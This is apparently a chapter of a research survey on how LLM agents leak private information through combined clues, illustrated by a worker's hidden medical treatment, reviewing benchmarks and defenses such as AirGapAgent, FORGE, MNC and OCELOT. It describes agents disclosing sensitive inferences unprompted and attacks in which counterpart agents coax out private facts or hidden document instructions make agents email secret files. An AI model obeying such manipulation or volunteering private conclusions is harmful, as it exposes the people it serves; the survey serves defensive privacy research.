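A version of the two-lists problem arises when each language-model agent in a company has access to a different table. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, built 119 scenarios of this kind. In one, an agent can match customer numbers to names, another has records of the medical products bought under each number, and a third has the insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can learn that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test. They would likely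 conclude that he is worried about his heart, though no agent has revealed that.

The questioner was an agent running on Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025. Patil and colleagues gave it a correct plan listing whom to ask and what to ask for, so poor planning would not cause a failure. They also ran harmless tasks that required combining answers in the same way, because an agent that refuses everything would otherwise look perfectly safe.

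They tested two main defenses. In the first, which they call the theory-of-mind defense, each agent considers all the questions it has received and tries to work out what the questioner is after. In the second, the agents share their records of the questioner's requests and vote, and a single vote against answering is enough to block the answer. The first figure in each cell below is the share of harmful attempts that failed, and the second is the share of harmless tasks that succeeded:

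| Defense | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Reasoning, plus the risky combination and earlier questions | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Guessing the questioner's aim | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Sharing records and voting | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

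The agents in the first row apparently offered no protection aimed at harmful questions, since the questioner failed just as often at harmless tasks. With Qwen3-32B, 31.1% of the harmful attempts and 31.1% of the harmless tasks failed. With Gemini, both failure rates were 34.1%.

When agents guessed the questioner's aim, they blocked most attacks, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell by 12 to 13 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and Gemini. Voting did not lower that share. GPT-5 did about as well without either defense, once it had the earlier questions and a description of the risky combination. Even with voting, the agents both blocked the harmful version and completed the harmless one in only 53% to 62% of matched pairs.

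These defenses would be harder to use in Dana's case. Their instructions describe the risky combination in advance and add that having only part of it is fine. Dana can't give a hotel's agent such a description without hinting at what she wants to hide. Voting also requires the agents to tell one another what the questioner asked. That is reasonable inside one company, but it would spread more information about Dana if the agents belonged to her firm, a hotel and a supplier.

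Unlike in Dana's case, the pieces in these scenarios also fit together exactly. A customer number either matches or it doesn't, so the experiment doesn't measure how well an agent weighs several uncertain clues. A stronger questioner than Qwen3-32B might get around a refusal by rephrasing the question or obtaining the missing piece elsewhere.

### An agent that draws the conclusion itself

Sometimes the principal's own agent combines the clues and shares what it infers. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an employee who asks an assistant to prepare an expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card identifying the guest as a competitor's recruiter, and a web search about whether non-compete clauses are valid. It concludes that the employee may be looking for another job, and says so in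 the report to the employee's manager.

Qiao and colleagues tested whether an agent would leak sensitive conclusions without being attacked. They invented 1,000 cases, starting each one with a sensitive conclusion and splitting the evidence for it among two to five sources, such as a calendar and a bank statement. No source was sufficient to support the conclusion alone, but each contained something the task required, so the agent couldn't ignore any of them. The agent chose from six tools, received fixed records from the ones it picked and wrote its answer. An answer counted as a leak if it stated or clearly implied the conclusion when the task didn't call for it.

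The six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and leaked the conclusion in 88.6% of cases. GPT-5.4 leaked least, at 86.4%. Leakage rose from 78.7% when the evidence came from two sources to 93.4% when it came from five. Human reviewers checked a sample and agreed with the automatic judgments of completion and leakage about 90% of the time.

When the models answered without extended reasoning, the best of three privacy instructions reduced average leakage across four models only from 89.4% to 86.7%. Turning reasoning on reduced it to 81.4%, and adding an instruction to include only what the task required reduced it to 69.8%, while task completion fell from 97.9% to 94.2%. Qiao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B to prefer answers that completed the task without including the conclusion. On a separate set of 500 cases, this training reduced leakage from 78.4% to 64.8%, and task completion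 fell by only 1.4 percentage points.

Every case was built to contain a hidden conclusion, so these figures don't measure how often the problem arises in ordinary work. But they do show that removing the most obvious facts may not be enough. If Dana deletes the clinic's messages before her agent starts, it may still find a pharmacy charge, a parking receipt from the hospital and two blocked mornings a week. If a report states the conclusion, the client can read it directly without having to infer it.

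Lahjouji and Colaco call leakage through combinations and leakage across sessions the two least-protected risks for agents that work with data. In their survey, only information-flow control covers both. It labels every value and keeps the labels when the agent combines values, so a sentence based on Dana's mail and calendar would keep the restrictions of both. It could stop her agent from sending its own conclusion, but it can't control what the client concludes from separate messages that the rule permits.

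### Counterparts that pool their messages

Suppose the client's agent sees only the blocked mornings, and a travel agency's agent sees only the ticket requests. Separately, they would estimate the chance of treatment at 7.4% and 2%, respectively. If they pooled their messages, the estimate would be 62%, or 24% if the clues are correlated. A separate history for each counterpart would show nothing unusual. A University of Waterloo lecture on database security lists this kind of pooling as a failure of query histories, and notes that people can combine results outside the database by talking.

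Neither agent study tests this. Patil and colleagues have one questioner collect answers from several agents, and Qiao and colleagues exclude collusion. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* cites work by Biswas and colleagues in which collusion increased leakage.

Information can also reach the client without any collusion. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* tested 485 scenarios in systems of different sizes and shapes, with no malicious agents. Disclosure to agents present only in the larger systems rose from 0% in the smallest system, which had no such agents, to as much as 52.2%. But a measure of leakage that ignored who received the information stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%. Measuring only whether information leaked would therefore have missed nearly all of the change.

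Asif and Amiri give a theoretical upper limit on how much a chain of agents, each with its own secret, can reveal. If each agent's output reveals at most ε bits about that agent's secret, the final output of a chain of five reveals at most 31ε bits about all the secrets together. The limit roughly doubles with each additional agent, but the actual leakage may be lower. Under the same assumptions, the final output can't reveal more about the first agent's secret than the first agent's output did. The limit doesn't apply directly to Dana's client, which collects many messages about one secret.

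### One counterpart under several names

A client can get around a limit alone by using several agents, each with its own allowance of 20 requests a week. One agent might handle project calls, another travel and a third staffing. Brewer and Nash saw the same danger with computer programs. If the wall applied to each combination of user and program, a user could open two rivals' files by using two programs, so they applied it to the human user.

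Dana's agent would have to keep one history for the whole client company. This is simple when all the company's agents use its name, but not when one claims to belong to an independent travel agency. The safest assumption is that all outside agents share what they receive, so Dana's agent would count everything it sends toward a single limit. But messages to Dana's other clients would then use up part of that limit, and her agent might refuse an ordinary request because of a message it had sent to somebody else.

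None of the agent experiments above includes a questioner that changes its name. A tester can cover this case by giving the attacker three accounts and checking whether it extracts more than it does with one. If it does, the agent's limits apply to each name rather than to the person or company behind it.

### Years of contact

More weeks of the same pattern don't keep multiplying the odds. After a few months, the odds change mainly on dates such as a clinic closure, and a longer relationship includes more of these dates.

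In the earlier calculation, a patient was ten times as likely as other people with the same pattern to be free on a morning when the clinic closed. If Dana was busy that morning, the odds fell by a factor of 0.625. Suppose the clinic closes on eight Fridays over two years, and these occasions are independent. A patient would typically be free on about three of them and busy on five, which multiplies the odds by:

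10³ × 0.625⁵ ≈ 95

This takes the probability from 7.4% to 88%, although most of the closures counted slightly against the treatment.

Neither of the two agent studies follows a counterpart over months or years, and Dana's test covers only 12 weeks. Extending that test to two years takes little extra work, since the tester can generate 100 weeks of calendar data as easily as 12 and let the attacker keep its records throughout.

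## Restricting the form of messages

Dana's rule permits three kinds of information but lets her agent word each message as it likes. A stricter rule could limit the words, the data behind them, or the whole set of messages the agent can send:

| Kind of rule | What it restricts | Version for Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a prompt | What the model tries to do | "Share availability, never reasons" |
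| Redaction | Words in the outgoing message | A filter deletes "clinic" and "treatment" |
| Access rules on source data | What the model can read | The agent gets busy times without titles |
| Allowed fields | What kinds of fact a message can contain | Date, city, free or busy |
| Fixed message types | Every message the agent can send | One of 40 one-hour slots |

### Instructions and checks inside the model

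An instruction is the easiest rule to add, but it doesn't hold up well when another agent tries to get around it. *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026) gave 12 invented users an assistant that could read their mail, calendars, and medical and financial records. The assistant planned a trip, a home purchase or an insurance package with a service provider's agent. That agent did its job but also tried to extract a private fact, giving a plausible reason for each request and dropping the attempt after a few turns if the assistant resisted. In one case, it asked about a home buyer's guests, supposedly to find a suitable room layout. The assistant was allowed to say that the buyer needed room for visiting family, but not that Lisa's parents come every month from Vancouver.

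The benchmark has 611 of these privacy attacks. In the travel cases, they succeeded 88.5% of the time against GPT-5, 55.8% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 27.6% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among these 2025 models, the ones that made better plans generally leaked more. The attacks often extracted facts unrelated to the task. Claude Sonnet 4 leaked 58% of such facts in the insurance cases and 72% in the real estate cases. Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to be cautious and consider whether each piece of information was necessary reduced the attacks' success rate only from 67.2% to 43.5%.

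These figures measure direct disclosure, because a judging model checked the assistant's messages for listed pieces of private text. The benchmark treats "needs guest accommodation for family visits" as safe, whatever the provider might infer from it. The 88.5% fell to 81.6% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-5 as the judge.

A more elaborate instruction can make the model check its message before sending it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in Action*, found that a model recognized private information 98.0% of the time when asked about it, but leaked private details in 33.1% of cases when given a task. Its written reasoning rarely mentioned privacy. Their remedy, PrivacyChecker, is a prompt that makes the model list every flow of information its message would create, describe each flow in terms of contextual integrity, decide whether it is appropriate and write the message accordingly.

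On 493 cases, PrivacyChecker reduced GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.1% to 8.3% and DeepSeek-R1's from 36.1% to 7.3%. GPT-4o's helpfulness score fell from 2.69 to 2.45 out of 3. DeepSeek-R1 still leaked in 36 cases. In 18 of these, it listed the flow but wrongly judged it acceptable, and in another 11 it judged the flow correctly but included the information anyway. In live tests where two agents exchanged email, OpenAI o3's leak rate fell from 24.3% to between 6.7% and 8.7%, depending on where the developers placed the check. When tasks required three tools instead of two, the rate fell only from 28.6% to 16.7%.

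Training can also give a model the same habit. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes rewarding models for completing tasks with only appropriate information. This reduced the leak rate of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 52.9% to 33.9%, with almost no loss of helpfulness.

The PrivacyChecker tests did not include an attacker trying to extract information. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* that checks of this kind are structurally weak, because the model makes its privacy decisions while reading text that an attacker controls.

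### Restricting what the agent can read

In *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), one model reads the user's task and data before the conversation and selects the items the task needs. A second model talks to the counterpart and can read only that selection. The first model never receives the counterpart's messages, so the counterpart can't persuade it to select more. If the task turns out to need another item, the system asks the user.

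The researchers tested this with 20 invented users. The attacker asked a single question with an invented reason for sharing the data, such as an alien invasion during a restaurant booking. An agent running on Gemini Ultra with access to all the data withheld 94.4% of private items when the question was plain, but only 45.2% under attack. With only the preselected data, it withheld 96.7% under attack, but it supplied only 87.3% of the items the task needed, compared with 98.2% with full access. These models are long out of date, but researchers still compare later defenses with this design.

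The selection works less well when the task description is vague. Without an attack, the agent withheld 96.8% of private items when the first model was given the specific task, but 68.6% when it was given only the general area, such as "health" or "recommendations".

The items that remain can also support inferences. In one of the attack tests, the first model had removed the user's gender in 73% of cases, but the second model declined to state it in only 39%. Bagdasarian and colleagues note that a model can guess gender or a name from an email address. (The 39% counts any answer as a failure, including a wrong guess.)

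Selecting whole items also works badly when a document mixes information the task needs with information it doesn't. An email about buying a house may give the number of bedrooms and the date of a fertility appointment. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) therefore make the data less precise before the agent sees it. A home address becomes "departing from the Paris area", and an age becomes "adult". A separate model, which never sees the counterpart's messages, makes these changes using rules that another model derived from earlier conversations.

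### Limiting what a counterpart can ask

A second part of the same system restricts incoming messages. A model converts each message from the counterpart into a fixed set of fields, such as room type and price per night. An ordinary program then deletes any field or value that isn't allowed and replaces names with labels such as "hotel_1", so nobody can hide an instruction in a hotel's name. If a travel agency's agent asks for prescription details to check "medical compatibility", the assistant never sees the request because there is no field for it.

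Abdelnabi and colleagues tested both safeguards on the ConVerse attacks. In the travel cases with GPT-5, the attacks' success rate fell from 88.5% to 29.3% with less precise data alone, to 20.7% with converted messages alone, and to 7.8% with both. Across all three domains, it fell from 84.7% to 10.2%. GPT-5's travel plans covered 95.6% of the required parts with both safeguards and 96.6% without them, and the quality ratings rose slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's coverage fell by about four percentage points.

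On the same benchmark, attacks succeeded 67.3% of the time against an adapted version of AirGapAgent and 5.5% of the time against the two-part system. The comparison somewhat favors the two-part system, because its rules came from the conversations of the two invented users in the test. On two other users, attacks on GPT-5 still succeeded only 9.1% of the time.

Most of the remaining leaks were permitted information given in too much detail. For instance, the assistant mentioned rock climbing and scuba diving instead of the benchmark's expected phrase, "high-risk adventure activities". The benchmark can't show whether a provider could identify someone by combining the vaguer facts. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that region, family structure, allergies, budget and blocked dates may together identify someone even if each is vague.

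A fixed form for incoming requests stops an active attacker from arguing with the agent but not from choosing revealing dates. For Dana, the form would have fields for a date, a time and a site, but none for asking why, so a client could not keep insisting on a reason. The client could still propose a call on the morning when the clinic is closed, because that is a valid meeting request.

### A rule against giving reasons

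A program outside the model can also enforce rules on what the agent sends. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents one called FORGE. It records which messages, files and tool results could have influenced each action. Before the agent sends an email or calls a tool, FORGE checks the action against written rules and blocks it if they forbid it.

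Suppose Dana's firm wants to bar her agent from giving reasons for being unavailable. It could write a rule based on the information's source, blocking any outgoing message that depends on a calendar title. Under FORGE, this rule would block even "free on Wednesday" once the agent had read a title, because FORGE treats everything in the model's history as a possible influence on its next message. The firm could avoid this by having a separate program read the calendar and pass only the busy times to the agent.

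Alternatively, the rule could block any message that contains a reason. Enforcing this on free text requires a classifier, which would have to judge borderline cases such as "she has a regular commitment". The simplest solution is to limit each message to a date, a half-day and "free" or "busy", which leaves no room for a reason. Each version can keep the agent from explaining why Tuesday mornings are busy, but the messages can still reveal that they are.

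FORGE's tests show the advantage of enforcing rules outside the model. In five trials, a document contained hidden instructions to email secret files to an outsider. An agent that had only a written warning sent the files every time, and an agent under FORGE never did. On a larger benchmark of hidden instructions, FORGE reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. The tests don't measure what a recipient could infer from permitted messages.

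Someone also has to write the rules correctly. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate an airline's written policy into formal rules five times. Two of the translations worked as well as the rules written by hand. The worst one blocked legitimate cancellations because it applied a condition for insurance claims to every cancellation.

### Counting the possible messages

With fixed message types, anyone can count the possible messages, and the count limits how much they can reveal. Suppose Dana's agent can answer a request only by naming one of the 40 one-hour slots in a working week. An attacker has one best guess for each message it might receive, so it has at most 40 different guesses. The chance that a particular message arrives and the matching guess is correct can't be higher than the prior probability of the value guessed. Adding up the 40 messages gives:

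P(correct guess after the message) ≤ 40 × P(correct guess before it)

A message with m possible values can carry at most log₂ m bits, so one with 40 possible values can carry at most about 5.32 bits. Fifty such messages allow 40⁵⁰ different sequences, so together they can carry at most about 266 bits. An active attacker can't raise this limit by choosing its questions well, because it can base each question only on what it already knows.

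The limit matters most for long secrets. A nine-digit number such as a US Social Security number has a billion possible values, or about 30 bits. Suppose an attacker has manipulated the agent into encoding the number in its choice of slots. The attacker's chance of guessing the number is at most 40 in a billion after one message and about 10% after five. The attacker could be certain only after the sixth. An agent that writes prose has no such limit in practice, since it could encode the whole number in the punctuation of one message.

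The strongest argument for a fixed structure is that it limits leakage regardless of how well anybody tested the agent. A cleverer attacker could do better than all the attacks reported in this section, but if the agent can send only 40 possible messages, seeing one can multiply the attacker's probability of guessing the secret by at most 40. Side knowledge changes the starting probability but not this limit.

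However, the limit doesn't protect a short secret. Whether Dana is in treatment is a yes-or-no question, so a message with only two possible values can reveal the answer. Always guessing "no" is already almost always right, so limiting an attacker to 40 times that success rate rules nothing out. Like maximal leakage, the limit also averages over messages, so a rare message could still prove that she is in treatment.

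Limiting the number of possible messages guarantees protection for a yes-or-no secret only if the limit is one, so that the agent always sends the same message. With more than one, protection depends on how the agent chooses among them, so the tester still needs the control runs. For example, with the same 40 permitted messages, an agent could pick from the whole week, which eventually reveals the gap in Dana's mornings, or only from Wednesdays and Thursdays, which doesn't.

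The count must include everything the recipient can observe. If an answer can arrive in any of 60 distinguishable minutes, there are 2,400 combinations of slot and minute, and the limit for one message rises from 5.3 to 11.2 bits. Silence also counts as a possible message. It barely raises the limit, since log₂ 41 is only slightly more than log₂ 40, but it can reveal as much as a refusal. Even an agent with only one permitted message can leak information through whether and when it sends that message.

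Safeguards can also cause delays. When FORGE blocks a message, it returns the reason and the agent tries again. If Dana's agent tried to explain medical absences more often than others, its replies would be late mostly when the absence was medical, so a delay would suggest the reason. The agent could avoid this by replying at fixed times and always sending something, with "no slot available" as one of the counted messages.

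A single text field removes most of the benefit of restricting the form of messages. A 20-character comment field that allows only letters and spaces can add up to 95 bits of information to each message.

### Fixed messages in Minimum-Necessary Communication

*MNC* (Minimum-Necessary Communication), published in August 2026, tests how much fixed messages reduce inference in practice. An application's developers list candidate messages for each purpose. For a scheduling request, these might be the full reason for an absence, an edited summary, a statement that a slot is feasible, or the selected slot alone. The system discards candidates that the recipient couldn't use or isn't allowed to have, and sends the remaining one with the lowest estimated risk. Each message also carries limits on who may receive it, how long it remains valid, and whether anyone may forward or store it.

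The main test used 200 scenarios in which several agents had to coordinate while keeping private information from one another. Three small open models each ran every scenario, giving 600 trajectories (complete records of a run) per policy. Excess attacker accuracy is the largest gain that any of five attackers made from reading the agents' messages, tool calls, logs and memory as well as the public result. "Direct disclosure" is the share of trajectories that stated the secret or a defined equivalent:

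| Policy | Excess attacker accuracy | Direct disclosure | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sharing | 0.326 | 43.8% | 37.3% |
| Monitor that controls only where messages go | 0.246 | 39.7% | 40.2% |
| Rewriting messages to remove private content | 0.063 | 3.8% | 32.5% |
| Fixed receipts | 0.035 | 2.4% | 52.8% |
| MNC | 0.035 | 1.8% | 56.7% |
| MNC with a ledger of earlier messages | 0.026 | 1.4% | 47.3% |
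| MNC with a ledger and a trusted broker | 0.017 | 0.9% | 37.8% |

The monitor did little to reduce leakage because an authorized recipient could still receive far too much. Fixed receipts reduced leakage as much as the full MNC system, so most of the gain came from the fixed form rather than the limits attached to each message. Rewriting came fairly close to both, with excess accuracy 2.8 percentage points higher than MNC's (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 5.1 points). Some of the remaining leakage was direct disclosure, so inference accounts for less than these totals.

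Surprisingly, agents completed more tasks when they shared less. MNC's runs used 23% less text than raw sharing, and small models may handle short messages better. A stronger model might not benefit in the same way.

The attached limits mattered after delivery. With the same message text, rewriting alone allowed 99.9% of forbidden uses, such as forwarding a message or retrieving it after it had expired. MNC allowed 0.4% and still delivered 99.6% of legitimate messages. But MNC can enforce the limits only where its own monitor handles every operation. Dana's firm can't run a monitor inside the client's agent, so it couldn't enforce a ban on forwarding her availability.

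The ledger adds up the estimated risk of everything the agent has sent, and the agent may not exceed a fixed budget. *MNC* tried five budgets, again with 600 trajectories each:

| Budget | Excess attacker accuracy | Task success | Agent gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 42.1% | 24.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.021 | 49.2% | 17.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.035 | 54.8% | 9.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.048 | 56.7% | 5.2% |
| 2.0 | 0.062 | 56.5% | 4.7% |

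*MNC* recommends a budget of 0.5. At that setting, however, the system leaked as much as MNC did without any ledger and completed slightly fewer tasks. The ledger helped only with the two smallest budgets, which cost between 7 and 15 percentage points of task success. (The budget test allowed the agent to use a broker in some cases, and its figures don't match either of the ledger rows in the main test, so it is safer to compare the budgets with one another.)

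### When the task needs private evidence

Sometimes a harmless message isn't enough because the recipient needs some evidence derived from private data. If Dana's client has to know whether she is fit to climb scaffolding, for example, a time slot doesn't answer the question. *MNC* includes 400 such cases. With raw sharing, agents completed 86.5% of these tasks but disclosed forbidden information in 58.4%. MNC reduced disclosure to 4.2%, but task success also fell, to 68.4%. Fixed receipts had about the same success rate, 69.2%, but disclosed forbidden information in 12.6% of cases.

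A trusted broker recovered much of the loss. It receives the private data, does the necessary work and returns only an approved result, such as "fit for site work". With a broker and a ledger, agents completed 80.4% of the tasks and disclosed forbidden information in 1.6%. They used the broker in 41.6% of cases. The broker was less useful in the main test, where the coordinating agent often couldn't fit the broker's answer into the plan. The agent had 293 planning failures of this kind, compared with 102 for MNC alone.

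### How far the results carry over

All three models in the main test had 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind current commercial agents. A larger model might follow the fixed form more reliably, but it might also reveal a secret in more ways through its choice of message. The researchers chose the five attackers themselves. One attacker could see which type of message the agent had selected and whether it had failed or used a broker, so the test covered some of what an agent can reveal by staying silent. None is described as using response times, although adding the broker raised the average from 0.60 to 0.91 seconds.

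People who knew what each task required wrote the candidate messages in advance. That is feasible for booking a meeting, but an agent that handles whatever arrives in Dana's inbox would need a new list for every kind of request. Even with a suitable list, a model may fill in the fields incorrectly. In a test of 50 further cases, agents completed 64% of the tasks when they wrote the permitted message themselves, and all of them when a program assembled it from the approved fields.

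The attackers also had more access than Dana's client would, since they could read internal logs and memory. But they didn't follow one person's calendar for months or compare it with a clinic's timetable.

### What a stricter form is worth

Direct disclosure is easier to prevent than inference. Sharing less precise data, limiting incoming questions and using fixed messages each prevent most of it, and a program outside the model enforces these restrictions more reliably than an instruction to the model does. The restrictions barely reduced task success in travel planning, but lowered it by 18 percentage points when the recipient needed private evidence.

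There is much less evidence on inference. The InferPriv results showed that a warning in the prompt can nearly eliminate direct disclosure but leave much of the inference. In a separate set of *MNC* tests, redaction and access rules for individual facts also left a measurable signal, because the remaining facts were related to the secret. Fixed receipts left no measurable signal. Fixed messages therefore have the best record so far, and they work by removing explanations and unnecessary details that a recipient could draw inferences from.

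Restricted message formats can't remove a clue that the task requires. If Dana's agent ticks a box for refundable tickets, the client learns as much as it would from a sentence asking for them. Her firm could instead buy refundable tickets for everyone and delete the box. That would make every trip more expensive, but the client could no longer infer anything from Dana's tickets. Her blocked mornings are harder to hide, because the agent would have to offer fewer times and may then fail to schedule the meeting.

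## Adding noise, budgets and private computation

Dana's agent could also limit what the client can infer by making the facts it sends less exact, by stopping before those facts together reveal too much, or by finding a meeting time without sending a calendar.

### Noise on places

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect an output, so it suits totals but would make a single person's location too vague for finding a nearby restaurant. Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Geo-Indistinguishability*, therefore let the protection weaken with distance. K is a random method that turns a true location into a reported one. For any two locations x and x′, a distance d apart, and any set Z of reported locations:

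P(K(x) is in Z) ≤ e^(ε × d) × P(K(x′) is in Z)

Here ε is measured per unit of distance, so the noise can hide which building Dana is in without hiding which part of town. At ε = 2 per kilometer, a report is at most 1.5 times as likely to come from the clinic as from a café 200 meters away, but it can be 22,000 times as likely to come from the clinic as from her office 5 kilometers away.

The agent adds this noise by moving the true location a random distance in a random direction. The distance averages 2/ε. At ε = 2, the average is 1 km, and 5% of reports are off by more than about 2.4 km.

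Repeated reports weaken the protection. Andrés and colleagues show that n reports of the same place, each with new noise, change the guarantee from ε to n × ε. If an agent reports one place every working day for a year, the errors mostly cancel, and the average of the 250 reports is about 70 meters from the true place. Dana's 24 clinic visits in 12 weeks would average to a point about 220 meters from the clinic. The agent can avoid this by drawing the noise once for each place and always reporting the same wrong point. The client could not then find the clinic by averaging, but it would still see Dana return to the same point every Tuesday and Friday.

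Primault, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2014), in *Differentially Private Location Privacy in Practice*, added new noise to every point in the GPS tracks of 536 San Francisco taxis and 61 people in Beijing. They then searched the noisy tracks for places where people regularly spent time, and matched each place they found to the nearest real one. Between 61% and 73% of the real places had a match, but this overstates the attack's success because a match could be far away. When the noise moved points by an average of 1.4 km, at most a quarter of the places found were within 200 meters of a real one, compared with about 80% when it moved them by an average of 0.3 km.

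Even so, the noisy places were enough to identify the right person in the Beijing group 63% to 90% of the time. The rate for taxi drivers was below 10%, since they all use the same airport and parking lot. Because of the noise, an app looking for restaurants within 500 meters had to search a wider area and discard 57% of the results at the weakest setting and 92% at the strongest.

Adding noise to locations leaves the times unchanged. In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025) studied the tracks of 100,000 people in a Japanese city. The publisher of the data had removed the city's name and replaced dates with day numbers. The researchers used the density of people to identify the city as Nagoya, even after adding noise with a radius of 1 km. To recover the dates, they found five weekdays on which people moved as they do on weekends and compared these with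 Japan's public holidays. Only a starting date of September 15, 2019 fit. Dana's client does much the same when it compares her free mornings with the clinic's closures.

### When a wrong answer is acceptable

In practice, the amount of noise to add depends on how much error the recipient can tolerate. Lahjouji and Colaco describe a "utility-first" approach, which fixes the accuracy first and then gives up as little privacy as that accuracy allows. For team hours, where one engineer can change the total by 40, keeping the error below t hours 95% of the time requires an ε of about 120/t. If the client needs the total for Dana's team of six to within 10 hours, ε is 12, and a single week's total can shift the client's odds about one engineer's hours by a factor of up to 163,000. At ε = 1, the same error bound is 120 hours, which is acceptable only for a much larger group.

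For the small team, the agent would do better to send a total that doesn't depend on Dana. Her five colleagues can supply 180 hours, so the firm could promise the client exactly 180 hours every week and have the agent confirm only that. The firm would give up the chance to sell the client Dana's hours.

Some bargaining offers can also tolerate noise, though the buyers in Rani's simulations paid slightly more for it. A meeting, however, needs a time that is actually free. Suppose Dana's agent reports each half-day truthfully with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and otherwise reports the opposite. At ε = 1, its reports are correct 73% of the time. Since her calendar is about 70% full, 46% of the half-days it reports as free would really be busy. The treatment affects 24 mornings in 12 weeks, so the combined ε is 24 and the protection would still be poor. Keeping the combined ε at 1 would make the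 reports correct only 51% of the time, which is little better than chance.

The firm can create similar uncertainty without giving false answers. Suppose it gives every engineer two fixed mornings a week without client meetings, and Dana takes Tuesday and Friday. Five mornings make ten possible pairs, so if the other engineers spread out evenly, a tenth of them have the same pair as Dana. The pattern is then 8 times as likely with a treatment as without one, instead of 80 times, and the chance that Dana is in treatment is 0.8% instead of 7.4%. The mornings stay blocked when the clinic closes, so the closure reveals nothing either. But a request for refundable tickets, if independent of the pattern, would still raise the chance to 14%.

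### A year of noisy releases

A privacy budget is a cap on the combined ε. Suppose an agent makes 250 noisy releases in a year, each with ε = 0.1. Simple addition gives a total of 25. The advanced composition theorem gives a lower total in exchange for a small slack δ, a probability that the method may add on top of the usual limit. *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) gives the formula for k releases:

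ε′ = √(2k × ln(1/δ)) × ε + k × ε × (e^ε − 1)

With a slack of one in a million, the first part is 8.3 and the second is 2.6, for a total of 10.9. The total grows more slowly than under simple addition because random noise makes some releases point toward the secret and others away from it. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) derives the exact limit, which is roughly 8 here.

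The advanced formula helps only when there are many releases, each with a small ε. At ε = 0.1 per release, simple addition gives the lower total ε for up to 34 releases. For twelve weekly totals released at ε = 1 each, addition gives 12 and the advanced formula gives 39. Both results are valid, so the agent can use the lower one.

An ε of 10.9 lets a client's odds on a guess rise by a factor of more than 50,000. A client that put the chance of Dana's treatment at 0.1% could raise it to 98%, so the guarantee gives her almost no protection. It still protects a nine-digit number, because an attacker's chance of guessing it stays below 0.01%. At an ε of 25, the factor is 72 billion, and even a nine-digit number has no guaranteed protection. These factors are upper limits, and a real client might learn far less. The limits hold even if the client chooses each question after seeing the last answer.

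To keep the year's total ε at 1, each release could have an ε of 0.004 by simple addition or about 0.012 by the advanced formula. For team hours, even the larger value means noise with a scale of about 3,400 hours. A budget that restarts every January would avoid this, but a client that stays for five years would get five budgets. *Metric-Normalized Posterior Leakage (mPL)* (2026) also notes that keeping a budget for each counterpart depends on reliable identifiers.

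A vendor could truthfully advertise "differential privacy" with any of these totals. Vendors may also describe such guarantees as making it impossible to re-identify anyone. NIST, the US standards agency, has published guidelines for judging these guarantees. A principal should ask for the total over the whole relationship.

### Estimated budgets for ordinary messages

The totals above are provable because the noise comes from a distribution that the designer chose. How much an ordinary message reveals must be estimated, as in the ledger in *MNC*. *OCELOT* (Xie and Li, 2026) describes a more elaborate system that checks everything an agent sends to outside services, other agents and its own remote language model.

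A small local model marks the parts of a message that relate to a private field, such as a birth date or diagnosis. For each part, it proposes leaving the text unchanged, making it vaguer, replacing it with a standard phrase, blacking it out or deleting it. An ordinary program then checks the proposal and looks up a number of bits for each part. It multiplies that number by 1, 2 or 4, depending on how trusted the recipient is, and adds the result to a running total. If the total would exceed the budget, the program tries a less revealing version. If no version both fits the budget and serves the task, it blocks the message or asks the user. Since an attacker might trick the local model, the program counts any sensitive part that the model fails to label at the highest rate.

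Xie and Li set the charges by simulating attacks. For each combination of field and operation, such as making a diagnosis vaguer, they collected at least 500 sample messages. They then used two open models to estimate the secret from those messages. The charge is the resulting rise in the probability of the best guess, measured in bits and set high enough to cover about 95% of cases.

Xie and Li compared OCELOT with several other safeguards on five benchmarks. The leakage and task success below are the lowest and highest averages across the benchmarks. In the last column, an attacker combined all the messages with public background information:

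| Safeguard | Leakage per task | Tasks completed | Secret recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCELOT | 0.27 to 0.49 bits | 89% to 93% | 4.2% |
| PrivacyChecker, which judges each message separately | 0.72 to 4.83 bits | 73% to 89% | 48.1% |
| CaMeL, which sends a field in full or blocks it | 0.43 to 0.83 bits | 49% to 67% | 9.7% |

When four recipients pooled their messages, they recovered the secret in 6.8% of cases with OCELOT and 57.2% with PrivacyChecker. OCELOT made tasks take 18% longer. On 200 tasks that people had written and labeled independently, OCELOT leaked 0.61 bits and the agents completed 85% of the tasks.

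A budget alone was much less effective than OCELOT. When Xie and Li added one to a monitor that could only send or block a message, leakage on their main benchmark fell from 2.84 to 1.42 bits, but task success also fell, from 90% to 78%. On the same benchmark, OCELOT leaked 0.31 bits with 91% task success, partly because it could send a vaguer version of a message instead of blocking it.

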